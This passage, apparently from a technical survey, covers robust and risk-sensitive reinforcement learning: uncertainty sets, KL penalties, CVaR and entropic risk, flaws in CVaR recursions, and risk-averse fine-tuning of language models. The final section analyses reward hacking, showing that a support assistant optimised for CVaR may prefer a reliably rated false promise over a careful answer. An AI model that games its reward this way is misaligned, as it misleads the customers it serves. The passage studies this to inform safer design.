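| Large | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An (s,a)-rectangular adversary can choose the worst response for each dose separately, so the planner always gives the small dose and can guarantee only 4. If the response must be the same for both doses, the planner can give the small dose five times out of eight and guarantee an average of 6.25. This is why the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to be random. But the guarantee covers only the average, and a patient with a strong response still gets the large dose three times out of eight.

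Limiting the divergences of a state's actions jointly reduces caution only if the joint limit is tight. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) uses a common version in which these divergences can add up to as much as the number of actions times the radius. The resulting set contains every model in the (s,a)-rectangular set with the same radius, so its worst case is at least as bad.

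Until recently, problems with s-rectangular sets were also slow to solve. Ho and colleagues speed up the update for each state by turning it into a search for the lowest value the adversary can enforce.

1. Guess a value for the state.
2. For each action, find the smallest change to its transition probabilities that brings its expected value down to the guess.
3. Add up these changes. If the total is within the adversary's budget, try a lower guess, and otherwise a higher one.

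Suppose a state offers two separate actions, both with the 10-or-0 outcomes, and the adversary has 0.1 nats for the two together. Lowering each action's value to 7.93 takes 0.05 nats, so the state is worth 7.93. The planner gets this value by choosing between the actions at random. If it always took the same action, the adversary would use the whole budget on that action and lower the value to 7.43.

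With S states and A actions, an ordinary round of updates takes time proportional to AS². The new method multiplies this by about log A for KL sets and log S for sets based on absolute differences. For the latter, the best earlier method was slower by a further factor of S. General-purpose solvers take time proportional to A³S³ in practice, which for 1,000 states and ten actions is about 100,000 times as long as an ordinary round, ignoring constants.

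None of this removes contradictions between states, like those in the nurse example. A more natural model of that patient has one unknown factor, the response to insulin, which affects all states together. In an r-rectangular set, the transition probabilities depend on a few such factors, and the adversary picks each factor separately. Efficient methods can evaluate a given policy on these sets, but finding the best policy is harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that even with two states, two actions and one factor, the best policy may have to change over time. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and others that (s,a)- and s-rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that allow state-by-state planning for every reward. The designer therefore usually has to accept some excess caution or restrict the problem further.

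### How much data a robust plan needs

In practice, planners estimate the nominal model from samples. Wang and colleagues ask how many simulated transitions an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy for KL balls. Ordinary planning needs a number proportional to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε is the permitted shortfall. For radii below 1, their new upper bound multiplies this by

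$$1+\min\Big\{e^{\kappa/p_{\min}},\ \frac{\sqrt\kappa}{p_{\min}},\ \frac1{p_{\min}}\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. With γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.001, the factor is about 3 at a radius of 0.0001 and about 350 at a radius of 0.1, leaving out constants. Rare transitions matter more as the radius grows, because the adversary can make them common, and estimating a rare probability takes many samples.

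At a very large radius, the problem becomes easier again. Once κ reaches ln(1/p_min), the adversary can make any possible next state certain. Planning then only requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a number of samples proportional to |S||A|/p_min is enough. However, the resulting plan treats even a one-in-a-thousand event as certain whenever it is the worst possible outcome. Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds on the number of samples don't always match. In the example they can differ by a factor of up to about 100, so it is still uncertain how many samples robust planning needs at moderate radii.

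Discounting is awkward for a pump that has to work for years, because it gives the later years almost no weight. Lu and colleagues study the long-run average reward instead, and prove the first guarantees for a limited number of samples that don't require every policy to keep moving through all the states. For KL balls, they keep the radius small enough that every possible transition stays possible, because removing a transition of probability p takes only −ln(1−p) nats. If a patient's only way out of a dangerous state has a probability of 0.001, a radius of just over 0.001 lets the adversary remove it permanently. Total variation and Wasserstein balls need no such limit, because they let the adversary reach the worst state from any other, so the long-run average doesn't depend on the starting state.

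### What a policy penalty insures against

As the earlier section on KL budgets explained, a KL penalty towards a base policy also has a worst-case reading. The penalty protects against uncertainty in the reward, but it does not make the policy robust in general. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that planning for the worst reward in a set, with known transition probabilities, is the same as ordinary planning with a penalty on the policy.

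The simplest case takes one line. Suppose the errors in the rewards of a state's actions form a vector Δ of length at most α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)+\Delta(a)\big)\ \ge\ \sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\alpha\,\lVert\pi\rVert,$$

with equality when Δ points directly against the policy. The length ‖π‖ is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and 0.71 if it divides its choices equally between two. Guarding against reward errors therefore favours spreading the choices. Training needs only the nominal simulator, because the penalty takes the place of the search for the worst reward.

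Derman and colleagues work in the other direction, deriving the set of rewards that corresponds to a given penalty. For a KL penalty, the most damaging reward change in the set is the one Brekelmans and colleagues found. The set depends on the policy, so the designer can't list its rewards in advance and check them.

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform base policy, so it protects against the same reward errors. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) show that policies trained with this bonus also solve certain robust problems with uncertain transitions. This could work because a policy that uses two routes to the goal equally fails only half the time when one is blocked. But the bonus rewards varied actions regardless of where they lead, so it doesn't help if both routes cross the same bridge and that bridge is blocked. Derman and colleagues criticise the result because it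 gives only a bound, applies to specific uncertainty sets, and treats errors in rewards and transitions separately.

A KL penalty on the policy doesn't account for errors in the environment model. Suppose the base policy chooses equally between two actions. One leads to a state worth 9 for certain, and the other has a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 0. Both are worth 9 on average, so the penalised policy still chooses equally between them for every β. A robust planner with a radius of 0.1 assigns the second action a worst-case value of 7.43 and never takes it.

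A divergence budget gives some protection against wrong transitions if it holds in every state, not only on average over simulated ones. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, so the environment's part cancels from the ratio when we compare two policies in the same environment. A policy that stays within 0.01 nats of the base policy in every state is therefore within 0.1 nats over ten steps, whatever the true transition probabilities are. If the base policy harms 1 in 1,000 real patients over those ten steps, the new policy can harm at most 37 in 1,000. This protection depends on how often the base policy harms real patients, which a simulator can't establish.

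### What uncertain transitions add

When the transitions are uncertain too, the penalty has to depend on the values of the next states. If the errors in a state's rewards and transition probabilities have lengths of at most α_r and α_P, Derman and colleagues obtain the penalty

$$\lVert\pi_s\rVert\,\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\,\lVert v\rVert\big),$$

where v lists the values of all states. They call such problems twice regularised, because the penalty involves both the policy and the values.

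On a grid of 25 squares, this method gave the same values as robust planning by explicit search for the worst model, but it took 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8 to evaluate one policy and 0.03 seconds instead of about 100 to find the best policy. Ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to learning from samples and to neural networks. The speed comparison is partly out of date, since the algorithms of Ho and colleagues also avoid most of the computation of explicit search.

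The simple formula makes plans more cautious than necessary. Ho and colleagues object that its worst-case probabilities may be negative or fail to add up to one. If a model has two states, both worth 9, errors in the transition probabilities make no difference, but ‖v‖ is 12.7, so the formula still subtracts 12.7γα_P from a policy that always takes the same action. The method also requires α_P to be below (1−γ)/(γ√|S|). At γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.002 for 25 states and 0.0001 for 10,000, which is too small to cover a seriously wrong simulator.

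### A tolerance for false readings

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested penalties on a related problem, in which the transition probabilities are right but the policy sees a false state. A glucose sensor might read slightly too high, or an attacker might alter its signal. The penalty they build on measures how much the policy's action probabilities change when the reading changes within a set limit. It compares the policy with itself, so it needs no base policy.

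If R is the largest absolute reward and γ is the discount factor, false readings can provably lower the return by at most 2R/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance between the policy's choices on true and false readings. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, returns can't exceed 100 but the multiplier is 20,000, so guaranteeing a loss below 10 would require an average distance below 0.0005. The bound explains why penalising this distance helps, but it is too loose to certify a trained policy.

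Earlier methods give the penalty a fixed weight, which designers find by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead set a tolerance, such as a 20% loss of return. Training raises the weight when the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance and lowers it otherwise, like the controller that adjusts β to reach a target KL. They trained three simulated robots and tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers. The next table compares the fixed weight with their closest equivalent, using the best of three tolerances for each robot. The attacked return is the lowest across three families of attack.

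| Robot | Fixed weight: normal, attacked | Adjusted weight: normal, attacked | Tolerated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903, 3,796 | 4,983, 4,802 | 50% | 4% |
| Hopper | 3,555, 1,129 | 2,276, 1,074 | 20% | 53% |
| Walker2d | 6,129, 401 | 5,763, 3,866 | 10% | 33% |

For Walker2d, the adjusted weight made the policy far more robust while only slightly lowering its normal return. For Hopper, it lowered the normal return by more than a third without any benefit under attack. The actual loss exceeded the tolerance for two of the three robots, which can happen because training estimates the loss from samples and leaves out part of the bound. A stricter tolerance doesn't always help either. With another version of the method, HalfCheetah's return under one family of attacks was 888 at a tolerance of 10% and 4,680 at 20%.

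The tolerance therefore has to be tuned, and only testing shows how robust a policy is. The fixed-weight policy for Walker2d had the highest normal return of the three policies that used this penalty alone, but it collapsed under attack. Testing also takes more computation than training. Training a policy took about three hours, while attacking it thoroughly took about 1,400 processor-hours.

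## Guarding against bad outcomes with risk measures

Risk measures address the remaining problem from the first section, the rare disasters that a good average can hide.

### Scoring one gamble

The return from the last section is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its mean and variance are both 9. The simplest cautious score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With a weight of 0.1 on the variance, the score is 8.1.

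The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Here it is 10 at the 50% level, because it does not depend on how bad the outcomes below that edge are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over that whole fraction. The worst half of outcomes consists of the 10% that return 0 and another 40% that return 10, so the CVaR at 50% is (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 8. CVaR equals the mean at 100%, 5 at 20%, and 0 at 10% or below.

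The entropic value is the certain equivalent that Howard and Matheson maximised. For a return X and a degree of risk aversion θ, it is

$$-\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta X}\big].$$

At θ = 0.5 this is −2 ln(0.1 + 0.9e⁻⁵), or about 4.5. When θ is small, the entropic value is close to the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, so a variance penalty approximates it.

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath set out conditions that a sensible score should meet in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) lists these conditions in a common form, shown below for returns.

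- Monotonicity: a return that is at least as high in every outcome gets at least as high a score.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount raises the score by that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every outcome doubles the score.
- Concavity (convexity, when the measure scores losses): a mixture of two returns scores at least as much as the same mixture of their scores.

A measure that meets all four is coherent.

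| Score | Value of the gamble | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | None |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 8.1 | Monotonicity, homogeneity |
| VaR at 50% | 10 | Concavity |
| CVaR at 50% | 8 | None |
| Entropic value at θ = 0.5 | 4.5 | Homogeneity |

The most serious fault is breaking monotonicity, which a variance penalty can do. With a variance weight of 0.2, a 10% chance of winning 10 and otherwise getting 0 scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. This is lower than the score of a certain 0, even though the gamble never yields less than 0. VaR can discourage spreading risk. At 15%, our gamble has a VaR of 10, but the average of two independent copies has a VaR of only 5, because there is a 19% chance that at least one of them fails. The entropic value does not scale in proportion to the outcomes. Doubling both outcomes of our gamble raises it only from 4.49 to 4.60.

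### The worst case behind each score

Every coherent measure is the worst mean over some fixed set of distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution q that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it is under the original distribution p:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\min_q\ \mathbb{E}_q[X]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\le\frac1\alpha .$$

To make the mean as low as possible, an adversary raises the probability of each outcome to its cap, starting with the worst, until the probabilities sum to one. These outcomes make up the worst fraction α of p, so the lowest mean is the average over that fraction. In the example, a cap of 2 lets the adversary raise the chance of a zero from 0.1 to 0.2, which lowers the mean to 8.

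The entropic value is also a worst case, but the adversary incurs a KL price instead of facing a cap:

$$-\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-\theta X}\big]=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[X]+\frac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

The proof is in the last section, as a step in deriving the formula for KL balls, with λ in place of 1/θ. The worst q is the exponential tilt, proportional to pe^{−θX}. At θ = 0.5 the adversary raises the chance of a zero to 94%. The mean falls to 0.57, and the KL penalty adds back 3.92.

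Replacing the KL penalty with a hard KL limit of ln(1/α) gives the entropic value at risk (EVaR). *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) studies it alongside CVaR. EVaR is coherent, and its value for the gamble at the 50% level is 4.2. It is never above CVaR at the same level, because any distribution within CVaR's ratio cap is also within the KL limit. The last section's worst-case value of 7.43 for a KL ball of 0.1 nats is an EVaR at about the 90% level.

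Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, place all these worst cases in one family, each with a different divergence. They also show that learning from samples is intractable for divergences that grow no faster than the probability ratio. Total variation is one of these, because it lets the adversary move probability onto a worst outcome so rare that a sample of any practical size may not contain it.

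### Why a KL budget is not risk aversion

A divergence budget uses the same sets of distributions as a risk measure, but the agent chooses the distribution. The quantiliser with q = 0.2 makes the best outcomes up to 5 times as likely as they are under the base policy, so its expected proxy reward is the average over the best fifth of the base policy's answers. CVaR at 20% raises the probability of the worst outcomes up to the same cap.

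For KL, the two problems differ only in sign. The best penalised score is β ln Z, where Z is the base policy's average of e^{r̃/β}. This is the entropic value with θ = −1/β, and a negative θ means a preference for risk. For the support assistant at β = 1, the base policy's ratings average 0.20 and the penalised optimum scores 0.31. With an equally strong aversion to risk, the same ratings would score 0.14. When β is large, the optimum is close to the mean plus the variance divided by 2β. More variance in the base policy's ratings raises the score because the agent can choose the high ratings more often and the low ones less.

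This applies only to outcomes that the agent chooses. As the last section showed, the penalised policy is indifferent between a sure 9 and our gamble. Some methods weight whole runs by e^{R/β}, where R is the return. These methods favour the gamble if they treat lucky runs as though the agent had chosen the luck. At β = 2, they would score it at 9.79, above the sure 9.

In the assistant example, the 0.2-quantiliser and the KL penalty both raise the average true reward above the base policy's, but they make the tail worse. Under the base policy, one answer in a thousand is a false promise worth −10, so the CVaR at 1% is −1. The 0.2-quantiliser makes the false promise five times as common, which lowers the CVaR to −4.5. The KL penalty with β = 1.3, the value that gives the highest average, lowers it to about −8.

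A ratio cap does at least limit how low CVaR can go. If the new policy can multiply the base policy's probabilities by at most 5, and the adversary in CVaR at 1% can multiply them by at most another 100, the combined factor is at most 500. So the new policy's CVaR at 1% can't be below the base policy's CVaR at 0.2%, which is −5.

### Plans that change halfway

Risk measures are harder to use when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. A static risk measure scores the return of the whole run. The plan that scores best at the start may call for a later action that is no longer best by the same measure when the agent has to take it.

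Suppose a coin toss comes first. Heads gives 20 and ends the run. Tails leads to a choice between a sure 8.5 and our gamble. The aim is to maximise CVaR at 50%. At the start, the worst half of outcomes is the tails branch, so the CVaR is the average return after tails. That is 9 with the gamble and 8.5 with the sure amount, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the agent recalculates after tails, the gamble's CVaR is 8, so it takes the sure 8.5. Recalculating therefore lowers the CVaR measured at the start from 9 to 8.5.

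The plan was right, because getting tails is already the bad luck that a 50% level guards against. After tails, the agent should therefore optimise only the average outcome. The correct level for the rest of the run depends on what has happened so far, which ordinary planning doesn't record because it solves each state separately.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, tried to solve this by adding the risk level to the state. They started from a correct formula for a fixed policy. If the first stage leads to state s with probability p_s, then

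$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\min_{w}\ \sum_s w_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha w_s/p_s}[X\mid s],$$

where the weights w_s sum to one and none exceeds p_s/α. In the coin example the adversary puts all the weight on tails, and the level there becomes 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 100%. Chow and colleagues then let the agent choose the best action for every state and level, and worked backwards as in ordinary planning. They claimed that this finds the best policy for all risk levels at once.

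Hau and colleagues showed that the claim is false with a one-decision example. The run starts in either of two states with equal probability. In the first, the agent can take 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second always gives 10. At a level of 50%, taking 0 has a CVaR of 0 and gambling has a CVaR of −14, so the best achievable score is 0, but the recursion computes 4.

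The error comes from the order of moves. In reality, the agent fixes its policy first, and the adversary then picks the weights that hurt that policy most. The adversary puts all its weight on the first state if the policy takes 0, and 0.4 on that state if the policy gambles. In the recursion, the agent sees the weight before choosing, so it takes 0 when the weight on the first state is below 0.6 and gambles when it is above. The adversary then can't push the score below 4. At a weight of exactly 0.6 the two actions tie, so the recursion may even select the gamble, whose true score is −14.

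A finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove the gap. Several later algorithms relied on the same step, and researchers had used the method to plan the motion of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suspect that people missed the flaw because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. A similar recursion for EVaR fails even for a fixed policy, although they give a corrected version. VaR avoids the problem because its formula maximises over the weights, whereas CVaR's minimises, and two maximisations can be swapped. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) as further evidence that the CVaR recursion misses the best policy.

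### Remembering the reward so far

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) found a method that Hau and colleagues' result leaves intact. It uses another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_y\Big\{y-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,y-X)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed target y, the best policy minimises the expected shortfall below the target. This shortfall is an ordinary average, so standard planning works once the state includes how much of the target remains. The planner solves the problem for many targets and chooses the best target at the start.

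In the coin example, a suitable target is 10. After tails, the gamble has an expected shortfall of 1 and the sure 8.5 has a shortfall of 1.5. The agent gambles, as planned, because the target stays the same. However, the amount remaining is a continuous number, which makes the planning problem much larger.

### Risk at every step

Ruszczyński (2010) developed another approach, nested risk, which applies a one-step risk measure at every stage to the reward plus the score of the next state. The agent then never reverses its plan, because each state has one score and one best action. In the coin example, an agent using nested CVaR takes the sure 8.5 from the beginning.

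Nested risk can be far too cautious. Suppose a patient has a ½ chance of losing one point on each of ten days, independently of the other days. The average loss is 5, and the static CVaR at 50% is a loss of 6.2. Nested CVaR at 50% gives a loss of 10, because the adversary can raise the chance of a bad day from ½ to 1 on every day. Under the original probabilities, a loss of 10 has a chance of one in 1,024.

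Chow and colleagues prove that static CVaR equals the worst-case average when an adversary can change the transition probabilities, as long as the factors by which it changes them multiply to at most 1/α along any run. The flaw in their recursion doesn't affect this result. Nested CVaR allows the adversary a new factor of up to 1/α at every step, so it is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set and is overly cautious in the way described in the last section.

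The same factor makes nested risk hard to estimate. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) note that error bounds for nested CVaR can grow as (1/α) to the power of the number of steps, which is ten billion for ten steps at α = 10%. They address only the risk that comes from the agent's uncertainty about its current state. If a glucose sensor leaves a 5% chance that the patient's glucose is dangerously low, which has a cost of 100, the average cost is 5 but the CVaR at 10% is 50. Their planner uses the CVaR as the cost of the current step and averages over the future as usual. The factor 1/α then enters the error bound only once, but the planner gives no extra weight to bad luck later on.

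The entropic value avoids reversals without nesting a new adversary at each step, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Without discounting, the value of a state is the reward plus the entropic value of the next state's value, with the same θ at every step. With discounting, θ is multiplied by γ at each step, so at γ = 0.99 risk aversion falls to 37% of its initial strength after 100 steps. The policy must depend on the time step, but it needn't depend on the reward so far. Entropic planning can also maximise EVaR, which equals the maximum over θ of the entropic value plus (ln α)/θ. The planner can solve the entropic problem for many values of θ and keep the best result. This maximises over both policies and θ, so the error that Hau and colleagues found in the CVaR recursion can't arise.

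### Learning from the worst runs

When the environment is too large to plan in, designers usually train a neural network with a CVaR policy gradient. The method collects N runs, finds the return q̂ at the edge of the worst fraction α, and estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla\ln\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where R_i is the return of run i. With 20 runs and α = 10%, it uses two runs and discards 18. The discarded runs include all the successful ones, so the policy can't learn from what went well, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues (2022) call blindness to success. Learning may also stop altogether. If all the worst runs have the same return, R_i − q̂ is zero for each of them.

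*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels below α. It writes the objective as a weighted sum of CVaR in its usual form and this average. The two terms are equal, so the aim doesn't change, but the VaR term can be written recursively, which lets the algorithm learn from every run. A network predicts the quantiles of the future return in each state. After each reward, the algorithm calculates which quantile the rest of the run must reach, and favours actions that make reaching it more likely.

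They tested this on three tasks with an obvious risky region, averaging over ten training runs.

- In a maze, the shortest route crosses a square with a random reward of mean −1 and standard deviation 30. The ordinary CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, because the worst runs had nearly identical returns. The new method quickly settled on the longer, safe route.
- In a lunar landing task, landing on the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 100. Only the new method came close to always landing on the left.
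- In a balancing task, one side of the track adds noise at every step. The ordinary gradient avoided it but learned slowly, while the new method learned quickly and avoided it too.

Return capping, a 2025 method that counts every return above a set level as equal to that level, also achieved high returns in all three tasks, but was less consistent in avoiding the risk. Luo and Delage say it is not yet known whether their VaR updates converge from any starting point. Their policies depend only on the current state, whereas the best CVaR policy may also depend on the reward so far.

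Muni and colleagues improve Bäuerle and Ott's method, the version that does keep track. In that method, the agent gets no feedback until the end of the run, when it learns its shortfall. They instead give the agent a reward at each step equal to the reduction in the shortfall. With a target of 10 and original rewards of 4, 4 and 4, the agent receives 4, 4 and 2. The total is always the target minus the final shortfall, so the best policy is the same. Value iteration on the original equation reaches the right answer only from carefully chosen starting values, and the equation's only bounded solution is zero everywhere. The new equation has one bounded solution, which value iteration reaches from any bounded start.

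The agent can calculate the next target for every current target from a single observed step, so one training run covers all risk levels. In a grid world with craters and unreliable steering, policies for lower α entered fewer craters and took a longer route more often. Storing values on a grid of targets introduces an error of at most γ/(1−γ) times the grid spacing, divided by α. With 5,000 grid points, γ = 0.95 and penalties of up to 10 per step, this bound is about 15 at α = 10%, on returns between −200 and 0. The method has so far been tested only on problems small enough for a table. Chávez and Li use the same step-by-step accounting for their whole family of risk measures. Their general bound on the number of samples grows with 1/α² for CVaR, so a 10% level may require 100 times as many samples as optimising the average.

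Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems that run indefinitely and measure the CVaR of the cost in a single period once the system has settled down. Their algorithm learns from one continuous run, updating an estimate of the VaR, the action values and the policy at different speeds. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, it came closer to the best CVaR on average than an earlier method, RED, and changed its preferred actions less often. The proof guarantees only a locally best policy, and only if training gets close enough to that policy late enough in the run. The measure also doesn't depend on when bad periods occur, so eighteen bad days scattered over a year count the same as eighteen in a row, even though a patient might survive only the scattered ones.

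### Risk-averse language models

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to toxic and negative text. They argue that limiting average harmfulness isn't enough, because many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Their method, RA-RLHF, keeps the usual KL penalty towards a base model, which they first fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. Training begins with all the runs in each batch, so that the model learns what success looks like. The share of runs used then shrinks at a constant rate until only the worst remain.

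RA-RLHF was compared with ordinary training on two tasks, continuing film reviews positively and continuing online comments without toxicity, using GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. RA-RLHF got better sentiment and toxicity scores from classifiers, with the clearest gains on the most negative and toxic prompts. It was also better on average over all prompts, which risk aversion alone can't explain. If ordinary training had found the policy with the highest average score for its distance from the base model, no other policy at that distance could have scored higher on average. So either ordinary training had not reached its optimum or the two policies ended at different distances. Part of the benefit may therefore come from practising on hard prompts.

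RA-RLHF trains for one fixed risk level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single policy that takes the risk level as an input, so users can make it more or less cautious without retraining, even at levels not used in training. The paper contrasts this method with Prompt Risk Control (Zollo and colleagues, 2024), which leaves the model unchanged and selects prompts using statistical upper bounds on measures such as average loss and CVaR.

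### When the hack is the safe choice

A high score in the tail is useful only if the score measures what we want. One of Chaudhary and colleagues' sample prompts calls a television film the most boring ever made, and the RA-RLHF model continues it by praising the acting and calling the film fun. The sentiment score rises from −2.92 to 0.29, compared with −2.84 under ordinary training, but the text makes little sense as a continuation of that review.

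Risk aversion can turn an honest policy into one that games its reward, because a hack often earns reward more reliably than honest work. Suppose customers rate a careful answer 4 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and always rate a false promise 3. A policy optimised for the average rating gives the careful answer, which averages 3.2. A policy optimised for CVaR at 50% makes the false promise, which still scores 3 by that measure, while the careful answer scores only 2.4.

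A risk measure can protect against a wrong reward only if it covers the designer's doubts about that reward. Suppose the company is sure that a careful answer is worth 1, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the promise is worth −10 instead of 3. The promise's average reward is still 2.35, but its CVaR at 10% is −3.5, so the risk-averse optimiser gives the careful answer. The company must already suspect that the promise is harmful, and must choose a CVaR level low enough to bring the promise's score below 1. At 50%, the promise would score 1.7 and the optimiser would choose it.
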